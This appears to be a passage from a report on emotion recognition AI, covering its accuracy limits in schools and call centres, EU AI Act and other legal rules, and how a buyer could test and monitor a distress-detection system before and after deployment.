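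The 86% figure warrants the same caution. The reported F1 scores for the six emotions range from 0.77 for anxiety to 0.89 for happiness, with a simple average of 0.83. Giving more weight to common emotions could produce 86%. The models were first trained on public datasets that included actors' recordings and JAFFE, a set of 213 posed pictures of ten people. Two educational psychologists reviewed 120 of the text model's answers and agreed with 85% of those for happiness and about 70% of those for anxiety. Seeing the model's answers may have influenced them, and nobody seems to have compared the answers with what the students said they felt.

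Federated learning protects the recordings, but the teacher still sees the result. One screen in the teacher's view shows a forum post with the label "anxiety" and a confidence score. The student's name is missing, but a teacher who knows the class may recognise who wrote the post.

### Different schools, ages and ways of paying attention

An emotion detector that works for one group of students may misread another. Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014) found in *Population validity for educational data mining models* that detectors carried over better between urban and suburban students than to rural students. Training on all three groups helped but did not remove the problem.

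Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) got a more encouraging result with data from 69,174 students who used an online maths platform for a school year. They grouped the students by demographic features and by how they used the platform. Models trained on one group did about as well on the others, and a separate model for each group was only slightly better than a general one. The larger dataset may have helped, but so may the choice of groups, because a detector can work equally well for two groups on one platform and still fail at a school unlike any in the data. Karumbaiah, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Using Past Data to Warm Start Active Machine Learning*, found that how much old data helped to train a detector at a new school depended partly on whether the school was urban or suburban.

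Culture affects how students show emotion and how observers label it. When researchers adapted BROMP for India, local colleagues told them that students would consider it inappropriate to show frustration. Observers would then rarely record it, and a detector trained on their labels would learn little about hidden frustration. Observers seldom qualify for a culture other than their own, and only three had when the manual appeared.

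The evidence is thinner for children. DAiSEE includes nobody under 18. Young children can usually say whether a feeling is pleasant, but they don't yet have adult categories for emotions, so asking them how they feel is a less useful check on the labels. *Decoding Social Cues*, a review of AI and emotional skills in school-aged children, classified 26 uses of the technology. Researchers used AI to identify students' emotional states in 14 of them and to teach specific emotional skills in only two.

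There is even less evidence on autistic pupils and pupils with attention disorders such as ADHD. Kar and colleagues included "non-neurotypical" people in the pictures they used to test their face model, but the 76% accuracy is for everyone in the pictures combined. Some autistic pupils listen better when they look away from the speaker, and a pupil with ADHD may fidget while following every word. A camera system that measures engagement by a still body and eyes on the screen would report both as disengaged. Gupta and colleagues suggest that engagement detection could help find early signs of autism or ADHD. This medical use would need clinical evidence, because a pupil could look away as a symptom, out of habit or because someone opened the door.

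### Systems in schools and on show

During the pandemic, some schools in Hong Kong used emotion recognition software while pupils did their homework at home. Yokoi (2021) reports that the software measured points on pupils' faces through their computer cameras to identify their emotions. It combined the results with their answering times and earlier academic records to produce a report. The report included a forecast of their grades, which earlier records can predict quite well without camera data.

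The newest products are tutors that talk. 第一财经's *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), a Chinese business news report, describes one at the World AI Conference in July. The tutor adapts its wording and pace to a pupil's understanding, changes of mood and earlier lessons. Wang Lin, a co-founder of the company that makes it, called emotional perception an important part of "understanding students". The tutor follows the pupil's state partly through voice activity detection, which normally identifies when someone is speaking. This could help it avoid interrupting a pupil who has paused to think, but a pause is weak evidence of mood. The reporter found that noise in the hall and differences in how people expressed themselves made such systems less reliable.

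The Guardian Nigeria's *When AI understands feelings* describes another tutor, Glowy, whose developer wants it to notice when a student sounds flat after a setback or stays silent for a long time before replying. The article is very positive, but Glowy is still an early test version.

### Students who know they are being watched

Students in the Moodle study rated their confidence in the system's privacy at 4.4 out of 5 on average. They were adults studying technology who had given their consent and could withdraw it at any time. A twelve-year-old in a compulsory lesson can't refuse as easily, particularly if the teacher who sees the results also gives the grades. The EU bans most emotion recognition in educational institutions.

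People can also change their behaviour when they know they are being watched, which affects what the system measures. Gupta and colleagues thought it highly probable that their participants had adapted their behaviour to the camera. In their BROMP manual, Ocumpaugh and colleagues ask observers to be unobtrusive in the classroom and advise against training more than one new observer at a time, because students become more sensitive to being observed. Unlike an observer, who leaves at the end of the lesson, a camera can be there every day, so students who expect it to affect their grades have a lasting reason to look attentive.

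The GazeTutor trial suggests that students can look attentive without feeling engaged. Its reminders made students look at the right part of the screen, although the effect faded with time. The students answered some questions better but did not report feeling more engaged or motivated. In a classroom, a camera-based system could rate a pupil as attentive for facing the front and nodding, even if the pupil understood nothing. A teacher would quickly discover this by asking the pupil to explain the last step.

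## What the law forbids and requires

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence passed in 2024, bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions except for medical or safety reasons. A school, for example, may not use a camera to infer that a pupil is bored. The Act classifies other uses as "high-risk", which places extra duties on sellers and deployers. Deployers must also tell people that a system is analysing them.

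### What counts as emotion recognition

The legal definition is narrower than the everyday one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, which defines an emotion recognition system as one with the purpose of "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Biometric data are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or heartbeat. The words of an email aren't biometric data, so Microsoft's sentiment scores for written messages fall outside the definition.

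*EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) quotes the ban as covering any AI system used "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education. The ban itself doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret it as applying only to systems that infer emotions from such data, which excludes inference from text alone. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban more broadly.

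Recital 18, an explanatory passage of the Act that the German firm DATUREX reproduces, lists emotions such as anger, satisfaction and amusement. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes the detection of obvious expressions, such as a smile or a raised voice, unless someone uses them to infer an emotion. Software that alerts a supervisor to loud speech is therefore not emotion recognition unless it also infers an emotion, for example by labelling the speech "angry". A supervisor who receives the alert may still wrongly conclude that the speaker is angry, just as the software might have.

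Engagement and confusion are harder to classify because they are only partly feelings. The law firm Hogan Lovells advises companies to consider carefully whether an inferred state is an emotion. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban covers schools inferring pupils' interest and attention.

Voice assistants are hard to classify because the definition depends on a system's purpose, and an assistant's main purpose is conversation, even if it responds to the user's tone. But the Act defines purpose partly by the seller's promotional materials, so a company that advertises an emotion-sensing feature will find it hard to argue that the feature has another purpose.

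### Where the ban stops

The table applies the Act and the Commission's guidelines to some borderline cases. A use listed as "outside the ban" may still be unlawful under other rules. The last column gives the most plausible reason for each distinction.

| Use | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its agents' emotions by voice | Banned | Power |
| The same call centre tracks its customers' emotions | Outside the ban | Power |
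| An employer infers emotion from written text alone | Outside the ban | Privacy |
| A camera detects that an employee is smiling | Outside the ban | Error |
| The software concludes that the employee is happy | Banned | Error and power |
| A camera detects that a driver is tired | Outside the ban | Safety |
| An employer screens staff for burnout or depression | Banned | Power and privacy |
| An adult chooses an online language course that infers emotion | Outside the ban | Power |
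| A school requires its students to take that course | Banned | Power |

*Recital 44* of the Act cites the systems' "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" among its reasons, the same three properties Barrett and colleagues used to review the evidence on faces. It also states that the systems are intrusive and can lead to discrimination, and that employers and schools have power over the people they analyse.

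The scientific objection applies equally to customers, because software is no better at detecting anger in customers than in agents. The law treats the two groups differently because agents have less power to refuse. A customer can often take their business elsewhere, but an agent who objects to the software may lose their job.

The evidence on error does not support the ban's exclusion of text either. A European school could use the text-only version of the maths tutor MathBuddy without breaching the ban, but not the version that uses a webcam. The developers' tests gave no reason to trust the text model more. The best argument for treating text differently is privacy, since pupils can control their words more easily than their faces.

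The distinction between smiling and happiness fits the evidence better, since an employee may smile only to be polite. The exclusion of pain is less convincing, because an app that scores a patient's grimace also draws an uncertain conclusion from a face. The fact that pain is a physical state doesn't make that conclusion more reliable.

The medical exception depends on a system's purpose, not its accuracy, which medical device laws address. The exception is narrow, and under the Commission's guidelines an employer can't use it to justify general monitoring of stress. A clinic may be able to use depression-screening software that an employer may not.

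A customer service call contains both the customer's voice and the agent's, so a system meant to score the customer's emotions will score the agent's too if it confuses the speakers. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* argues that companies need safeguards against also detecting workers' emotions. The ban doesn't clearly prevent a manager from judging the agent by the customer's anger, because the system has then inferred only the customer's emotion.

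### When each rule applies

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, largely because the technical standards were late. It did not change the ban on emotion recognition or the duty to inform people.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people | 2 August 2026 |
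| High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Many existing products may escape the high-risk duties even after 2 December 2027, because the duties apply to systems put on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly. A private call centre could therefore keep using an old emotion model indefinitely without complying, while a competitor that bought a new and better-tested one would have to comply. The ban also covers systems that were already on the market.

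*Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission's list of questions and answers, allows a grace period only for marking AI-generated content, not for the duty to inform people. Read literally, though, the exemption for older systems might also cover that duty.

The category is broad. The high-risk list in Statewatch's *Annex I* names systems "intended to be used for emotion recognition", wherever their use is lawful. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the Commission's draft guidance on the category includes smartwatches that detect feelings from biometric data such as heart rate. A watch that only reports heart rate would not infer an emotion.

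### What people must be told

*Article 50*, on the European Commission's website, requires deployers to tell everyone exposed to an emotion recognition system that it is operating. They must do so clearly, in an accessible form, and no later than the first exposure. Systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime are exempt, subject to safeguards.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the duty covers analysis after the event as well as live analysis. A bank that analysed recorded calls overnight, as Budapest Bank did, would have to tell callers. Children must receive the information too. The guidelines suggest written notices, icons or spoken messages, and give the example of a pop-up before a computer game that records the player's face.

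The Act doesn't require the notice to explain why the deployer is using the system or to state its error rate. A caller might hear "We use emotion recognition on this line" and still not know whether the result will affect their place in the queue. The Commission stresses that informing people doesn't make an unlawful use lawful.

### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, fills some of these gaps. A company must have a legal basis for processing people's data and must tell them why it is doing so. A use that falls outside the AI Act's ban may still be unlawful under the GDPR, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes. Budapest Bank was fined under the GDPR before the AI Act existed.

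The GDPR and the AI Act define biometric data differently. Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they can identify a specific person, and they get the law's strictest protection when a company uses them for that purpose. The AI Act's definition doesn't require that the data can identify anyone. Software that analyses a caller's tone without trying to recognise the caller can therefore be a biometric system under the AI Act but fall outside the GDPR's special rules for biometric data. If the software infers depression, however, it produces health data, which the GDPR also specially protects.

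### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR's main principles after leaving the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban. In 2022 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations against emotion analysis. Marda and Jakubowska, who campaign for digital rights, cite the regulator's view that the tools may never work. In a 2025 strategy on AI and biometrics, the regulator said it would set a high bar for the lawful use of AI to infer emotions from physical or behavioural characteristics. A company that can justify its system may therefore still be able to use it lawfully.

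American rules vary by state. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry or a voiceprint. Since 2020, Illinois has also required employers that use AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants how it works and get their consent. Neither law bans emotion recognition. Applicants who need the job may also not feel free to refuse consent.

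A third Illinois law, passed in 2025, forbids licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states, which reserves that judgement for a licensed person. The EU exempts therapeutic systems from its ban, leaving room for a possible medical benefit. A therapist in Vienna might therefore be allowed to use a tool that could be illegal for one in Chicago.

### Enforcement

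National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law, enforce most of these rules. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. For large companies, the limit is whichever figure is higher. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €140 million for monitoring its agents' emotions, and up to €60 million for not telling customers that it uses similar software on them.

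People can complain to an authority only if they suspect that a system is analysing them. An employee may notice a score on a performance review, but a customer who waits longer because software misread their voice has no obvious sign that anything went wrong, so the notice is important despite its limits.

### Arguments for a wider ban

*In the name of security (against science)* (Caso, 2025) argues that the EU has reversed the precautionary principle, under which regulators restrict a technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. The Act acknowledges serious doubts about the science but bans emotion recognition only in a few settings. Caso is right that these doubts also apply in other settings, but they don't by themselves justify a total ban, because some mistakes, such as those made by smart glasses for autistic children, are easy to correct.

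Marda and Jakubowska, of the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, go further and call the technology's foundations discriminatory and pseudo-scientific. EPIC also told the Dutch data protection authority that such systems are categorically flawed. "Pseudo-scientific" fairly describes a product that claims to read anger from a scowl, but it is too strong for the whole field, since faces and voices carry some information about feelings. The human rights argument is stronger because it would hold even if the software made no errors.

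Others object to what the Act allows the state to do. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* reports that an anonymous EU civil servant is worried that police and migration officers can still use the technology. One example is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to develop an AI lie detector for travellers. If an imbalance of power justifies a ban in offices, it is hard to see why border posts should be exempt. A traveller can't choose another border authority and may have more to lose than an employee.

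Germany's consumer federation, the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, proposed in its *Public Consultation of the European Commission on High-Risk AI Systems* (2025) that chatbots and companion bots be treated as high-risk, rather than banned, if they infer emotions from biometric data. This would cover a companion bot that infers loneliness from a user's voice, but not one that infers it from typed messages.

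### Arguments for narrower rules

Criticism of the science behind emotion recognition has held up well. The technology has real benefits in some cases, such as on automated phone lines where nobody would otherwise notice a frustrated caller, but a possible benefit to callers is a weak reason to let employers monitor staff. The Genetic Literacy Project's opinion article *EU poised to crack down on AI 'emotion recognition' capability, fearing abuse* (2023) called the planned EU restrictions a mistake, arguing that most criticism of the technology was misguided and ignored its potential benefits.

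A better argument for narrower rules is that the harm depends on what the deployer does with the result. A prompt that only the agent sees does less damage than a score that affects their pay, but the Act's text bans both. The Commission's 2025 guidelines soften the ban by allowing a call centre to use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results don't reach the human resources department or affect the person's job. The Act contains no such exception, so an employer that relies on the guidelines is taking a legal risk. The employer would also have to convince employees that nobody else will see the scores.

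### Whether the reading has to be right

*Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, will require high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sellers to declare that level in the instructions. It sets no minimum and doesn't specify what the system's answers must match. A seller could report 80% agreement with annotators who listened to actors, and a buyer could think this means the software correctly identifies what 80% of real customers feel.

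The same article requires developers to limit feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. This could help when staff confirm the software's mistakes and the developer then trains it on their answers. But a system without such loops can still reproduce the errors in its original labels.

One of the 2026 amendments makes it easier to test for unequal errors. Both sellers and deployers may now, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to detect and correct bias. A call centre could use health data to check whether its software flags people with speech disorders too often, although biased labels could still hide the problem.

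The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people demand corrections. A customer could use this to challenge a record marked "angry", but the company might reply that the record accurately reports the software's estimate. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. A customer might learn that a high anger score led to the decision, without the company having to show that the customer was angry.

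## What evidence to demand before and after deployment

An energy supplier is considering software that analyses calls to its billing line and alerts a supervisor when a caller is distressed. The supervisor can join the call and offer a payment plan. The seller advertises 90% accuracy, but that figure could come from recordings of actors, and it doesn't show how many distressed callers the software misses. The supplier should ask for an assurance case, which *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a claim about a system is true.

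*Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) explains how engineers build an assurance case. They start with a claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller claims until evidence, such as a test result, can support each one. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which applies the method to a computer model of British airspace, says they also record the context of use and their assumptions.

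"90% accurate" is too vague to be the main claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, recommends that the main claim identify the software version, the operating conditions, who has authority over what, and how much risk is acceptable. The supplier could claim that version 4 of the software, used on the English-language billing line, will alert a supervisor to at least 70% of distressed callers, with at most four false alarms for each correct one, and that these callers will be more likely to get the help they want than they are now. The table divides this claim into five smaller ones.

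| Claim | What the seller might offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Distressed" means something callers would recognise | A definition for annotators | Callers' own reports |
| The labels are sound | Majority labels | Each annotator's answers |
| The software works on this line, for every group of callers | 90% accuracy on acted speech | Results from the supplier's own calls, by group |
| It signals when it is unsure | A confidence percentage | Tests on ambiguous calls and bad lines |
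| The alerts help callers | Praise from other companies | A comparison with calls without alerts |

This case fails at every step, even if everything in the middle column is true. Several pieces of evidence can also share a fault. If the seller used the same annotators' labels to measure accuracy, calibration and differences between groups, three reassuring reports could all be wrong because the annotators mistook tired callers for distressed ones.

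### Distressed according to whom

*Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) distinguishes between the emotion a speaker feels, the emotion they are trying to convey and the emotion others perceive. The supplier wants to help people who feel distressed, including those who hide it, so the natural measure is the caller's own report. Within minutes of the call, the supplier could send a short survey asking whether the caller was upset and whether they would have liked more help.

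The survey answers will have some bias. A caller whose problem was solved may play down how upset they were, and the most distressed callers may hang up and ignore the survey. The supplier can phone a random sample of the people who didn't reply to find out how much they differ from those who did.

Some critics believe no test can validate software that infers inner states. A survey answer is also outward behaviour, so a match between alerts and answers doesn't prove what anyone felt. Mohammad agrees that machines cannot infer a person's true emotional state, but thinks they can infer limited aspects of it well enough to be useful, much as translation software can be useful without understanding the text.

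The supplier can avoid most of this dispute by claiming only that its software predicts a specific outcome, such as which callers will report being upset or which will accept a payment plan. It can test that claim, and predicting who will accept a plan is enough to decide whom to offer one. The supplier must then limit its advertising to the same claim. Software that predicts who will accept a payment plan may have learned to recognise people who are short of money, so the supplier could not advertise it as detecting how customers feel.

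The supplier should stop here if the seller can't state what the software predicts, or if alerts match callers' reports little better than chance. Good agreement with annotators can't substitute for agreement with callers, because in the simulated support chats described earlier, annotators agreed with each other about three times as well as they agreed with the customers.

### Who labelled the calls

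The supplier needs each annotator's answers, the instructions they followed, and how much of each call they heard. It should also ask whether the annotators were familiar with its callers' accents. Agreement on the "distressed" label matters more than overall agreement, which can be high just because most calls are calm. If agreement on that label is close to chance, or the seller has kept only the majority labels, the supplier has no sound basis for trusting the test results.

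ETSI's *Requirements for Emotion Detectors used for Telecommunication Measurement Applications* (2016), a specification from a European telecoms standards body, advises buyers to choose detectors trained on recordings of spontaneous, real-life emotions, with emotions that researchers provoked in volunteers as the second choice. If another AI model labelled the calls, people should check a random sample, including calls the model labelled calm.

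### Silent running

In silent running, the software analyses live calls but nobody sees its alerts, so they can't influence how supervisors and agents treat callers or how callers later describe the conversation. The supplier then compares the alerts with callers' survey answers. The software still processes people's voices, so the legal duties to inform callers and protect their data apply.

The test needs enough distressed callers to measure sensitivity, the share of them that the software detects. For a 95% confidence interval, the number is approximately

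n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

where s is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. If the supplier expects 80% and wants a margin of five percentage points, it needs

3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 distressed callers

If it has no idea what to expect, it should use 50%, which gives the largest answer, 385.

Distressed callers are a small minority. If they make up 2% of callers, the supplier needs about 12,300 survey answers to find 246 of them. If a quarter of callers reply, it has to invite about 49,000. The measured sensitivity must also be well above the minimum in the claim. A result of 72%, give or take five points, doesn't establish that the software detects at least 70% of distressed callers.

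These numbers are too small to compare groups. Suppose 20 of the 246 distressed callers are over 75 and the software detects 16 of them. The estimated detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. The supplier can survey extra callers from the groups it is most worried about, or run the test for longer. It should not launch if the software clearly misses a larger share of distressed callers in one group than in others, or produces more alerts than supervisors can answer.

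A system can pass a formal assessment even if it is much less accurate for one age group. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed their own face analysis software using a questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The software was an improved version of a program from an art installation, and it had to tell anger, fear, calm and surprise apart. It was 68.2% accurate overall, above the 60% minimum, and passed on reliability and fairness. But it was only 45.6% accurate for people aged 70 and over.

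Autischer and colleagues left this gap because they couldn't find more pictures of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They acknowledge that it would need fixing before certification for other uses. An energy supplier has many older customers, so it should not launch a system with the same result. The test pictures came from the same public collections as the training pictures, so the assessment doesn't show how well the software would work on visitors to the installation.

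Even the age comparison is approximate, because the original pictures had no age labels and the researchers used another program to estimate ages. If a quarter of the people that program placed in the oldest group were really younger, and the emotion recognition software was 68% accurate for them, it would be only about 38% accurate for those who were 70 or over.

### Ambiguous calls and bad lines

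The supplier should test the software's uncertainty signal on two sets of calls. The first contains clear recordings that a panel of listeners disagreed about, for example because a caller laughs while describing an unpaid bill. The software should report that the caller may be distressed. The second contains calls unlike the training data, such as those with dropouts, a loud television, a speakerphone or another language. The software should give no reading for these calls.

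A good result on the first set doesn't guarantee one on the second. In Inoshita and Ueno's facial expression system, the score meant to detect ambiguity ranked a face that had strongly divided annotators above another face about 90% of the time. But the score meant to detect unfamiliar pictures ranked a badly damaged picture above a clean one only 70% of the time. A seller that published only the first result would make the system look much more reliable at flagging doubtful cases than it is.

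Inoshita and Ueno also trained one version of their system on some kinds of damage and tested it on others. The supplier can run a similar test by not telling the seller which kinds of noise it will use. It should also test the software without the transcript, since transcription may fail on a bad line. Larsen and colleagues found that a text model often chose "neutral" for utterances that an audio model labelled sad or angry, so losing the transcript could change the kinds of errors as well as their number.

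Higher confidence is not necessarily an improvement. When Autischer and colleagues improved their software, its average confidence rose from 27% to 78.7%, which they counted as a gain in reliability. The old version was underconfident, since it was about 54% accurate. The new version was 68.2% accurate, and if its confidence was measured on the same test pictures, it is overconfident by about ten percentage points.

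The supplier should reject software that keeps reporting high confidence on bad phone lines while its errors increase. The supplier should also check what happens when the software gives no reading for a caller. If the supervisor's screen shows that caller as calm, the supervisor can't see the uncertainty they need to know about.

### Whether the alerts help

The supplier can test whether a supervisor's intervention helps by having the software analyse every call but show supervisors only a random half of its alerts. It then asks callers in both groups, those whose alerts were shown and those whose alerts were hidden, whether they got the help they wanted, and counts repeat calls and complaints. Both groups include callers wrongly flagged as distressed, so the trial also measures any harm the intervention does to them.

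Before the trial, nobody knows whether the alerts help distressed callers, so withholding them is not clearly unfair. Agents can still call a supervisor, and the supplier should exempt any emergency procedure from the trial.

A second comparison would test whether emotion alerts help more than alerts based on account records, such as missed payments or a disconnection notice. In randomly chosen weeks, the supplier could replace the emotion alerts with the same number of account-based alerts. If those help just as much, the supplier doesn't need to analyse anyone's voice.

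*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a "comparative" argument, which infers that a system is safe because it is no worse than a baseline. This argument is weak if the baseline is poor. On a billing line where nobody helps distressed callers, almost any alert could be an improvement, so the supplier should compare the software with the best simple alternative. If the emotion alerts don't beat that alternative, the supplier should not deploy them, however accurate they are.

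### Monitoring after launch

Once supervisors can see the alerts, they may judge the software by the callers it flags. Suppose it handles 100,000 calls a month and sends 5,000 alerts, of which 1,500 are correct. Supervisors can calculate that 30% of alerts are correct, but not how many distressed callers the software missed.

To estimate how many distressed callers the software misses, the supplier has to survey callers who were not flagged. Suppose 5,000 randomly chosen ones reply and 25 report that they were distressed. That is 0.5%, or about 475 of the 95,000 unflagged callers, so the software detected 1,500 of about 1,975 distressed callers, or 76%. If 150 had reported distress, the supervisors would have seen the same alerts, but the software would have missed about 2,850 people and detected only 34%.

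The 76% sensitivity estimate is uncertain because it depends on only 25 people. The true sensitivity could plausibly be between 68% and 83%, and about 10,000 replies would narrow this range to roughly five points either way. The supplier can spread the survey over several months but should start a new estimate after each software update, since the new version could be worse.

Performance can also change without an update, which engineers call drift. Winter bills may bring more distressed callers, or a new phone system may alter how voices sound. Either could cause a sudden rise in alerts, and only callers' reports can show which did. The supplier should therefore decide in advance when to pause the alerts, for example if estimated sensitivity falls below 70% or the share of calls without a reading doubles.

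The override rate, the share of alerts that supervisors dismiss, shows how they use the system. If 70% of alerts are false, supervisors should dismiss roughly that share after listening to the call. A rate of 5% would suggest that they trust the alerts too much, and one of 98% that they have stopped paying attention to them. The supplier can check by comparing the supervisors' decisions with what callers later report.

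Complaints are a weaker guide, because callers whom the software missed have no reason to know that an alert was possible. A month without complaints therefore isn't evidence that the software missed no one. When the supplier learns of a serious error, it should record the software version, the quality of the line, the reading and its confidence, who saw it, what they did and what the caller said afterwards. These records should include misses found through surveys. If the supplier retrains the software only on alerts that supervisors have checked, the training data will exclude the callers whom the software missed.

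### Letting callers correct a reading

Contestability is a person's ability to see, correct or refuse what a system has inferred about them. Mohammad cites researchers who consider it more important than explaining how the system works. For example, a caller who learns that the software detected strain in her voice still needs a way to tell the supplier that she had a cold.

In 2026 Ryan Sangbaek Kim proposed affective sovereignty, the principle that people remain the final interpreters of their own emotions. In *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, Kim describes a job applicant whom software scored as unenthusiastic after a video interview. She had been nervous, and in her culture restraint signals respect, but she had no way to contest the score.

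Kim's design adds two penalties to the usual one for wrong predictions: one for contradicting a person's own report and one for manipulating their emotions. When the system is uncertain, or an action would go against the person's stated preferences, it prompts the person to confirm, correct or decline the reading. Kim measures how often the system contradicts people and how often it repeats a mistake after being corrected.

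In a computer simulation, the design reduced contradictions from 32.4% to 14.1% and repeated mistakes from 36.4% to 13.2%, but it left about 70% of decisions to the user. If the first measure counts contradictions as a share of all decisions, handing a random 70% of decisions to the user would have reduced it to 9.7%, lower than the design achieved. If it counts only the decisions that the system kept, the improvement is real. Kim has planned a study with 48 people, which should also show whether they tire of being asked.

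In *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap*, Kim argues that the principle gives people the final say over what a reading means, even though they can misjudge or conceal their feelings. It still allows a reliable system to prompt a question, a warning or some limited action. A supervisor could offer help to a caller who denies being upset, for example, but the supplier should not record the denial as false.

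Kim and Inoshita disagree about why people should have this authority. Inoshita derives it from the limits of measurement and the premise that a system has no authority over what it can't measure. Inoshita answers the possible objection that this premise assumes the conclusion by saying that it applies to any instrument, since a scale marked in grams can't settle a difference of half a gram. Inoshita adds that the limits of emotion recognition need separate proof.

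Inoshita's argument allows a system some authority when an emotion is barely ambiguous. Kim thinks people should keep the final say even then, because predicting someone's emotion well doesn't confer a right to decide what it means. Kim's position protects people more firmly, but it depends on an ethical commitment that better evidence about accuracy can't supply. Inoshita's argument also needs the premise that callers know more about their own history and circumstances than any outside observer, because the limits of measurement alone don't show that the caller should decide.

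People can give up some privacy by correcting a reading. A caller who changes "distressed" to "grieving" may tell the energy supplier more than she wanted to. She should be able to delete the reading, or refuse the analysis altogether, without giving a reason or losing her place in the queue. The supplier can test this with trial calls before launch, and should not launch if refusing leads to worse service. It should also check whether the software repeats a reading on the next call after someone has corrected it.

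### Standards and checklists

IEEE 7014, the *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), gives guidance on developing, deploying and retiring systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotions. IEEE, an international engineering association, offers it free for personal use. *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?*, an article also published by IEEE, argues that makers must explain to anyone affected how their systems select and interpret emotional data and act on the results. An energy supplier could use the standard to plan its project, but it could not tell from a seller's claim to follow the standard how many distressed callers the software misses.

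IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026) extends the guidance to general-purpose assistants and companions. According to the Emotional AI Lab, it recommends that companies avoid exploiting emotions, protect children and vulnerable users, and back their claims with evidence. Andrew McStay, who chaired the working group, asked in *Emulated Empathy* (2025) whether a "soft-law" standard can counter the risks. Soft law is not legally binding, so buyers who want sellers to follow the guidance should write it into the contract.

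Mohammad's ethics sheet lists 50 considerations, from the choice of emotions to privacy. It is especially useful early in a project because it covers who benefits from automation and whether the project should go ahead at all. It also recommends reporting results separately for different groups and testing on several datasets. However, it focuses on written text and sets no minimum accuracy. Mohammad warns against "ethics washing", or paying attention to ethics only for appearances, and a company could use this checklist that way too.

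ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. A certificate shows that a seller has management procedures, but Autischer and colleagues point out that the standard is not a technical specification for any individual system. The Fraunhofer questionnaire examines individual systems in six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Using it led Autischer and colleagues to find faults in their own software that the original accuracy figures had not shown, but they assessed only two of the six areas. Passing the assessment also doesn't establish compliance with the EU's AI Act.

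ETSI's specification sets a provisional minimum reliability of more than 90%, but ETSI wrote it to remove emotional recordings from tests of phone sound quality. Sellers may measure reliability in several ways, including the percentage of correct answers. By that measure, software that never sent an alert would score 98% on a line where 2% of callers are distressed. The specification also calls for full-band audio, preferably with 48,000 samples per second, whereas a traditional phone line provides 8,000.
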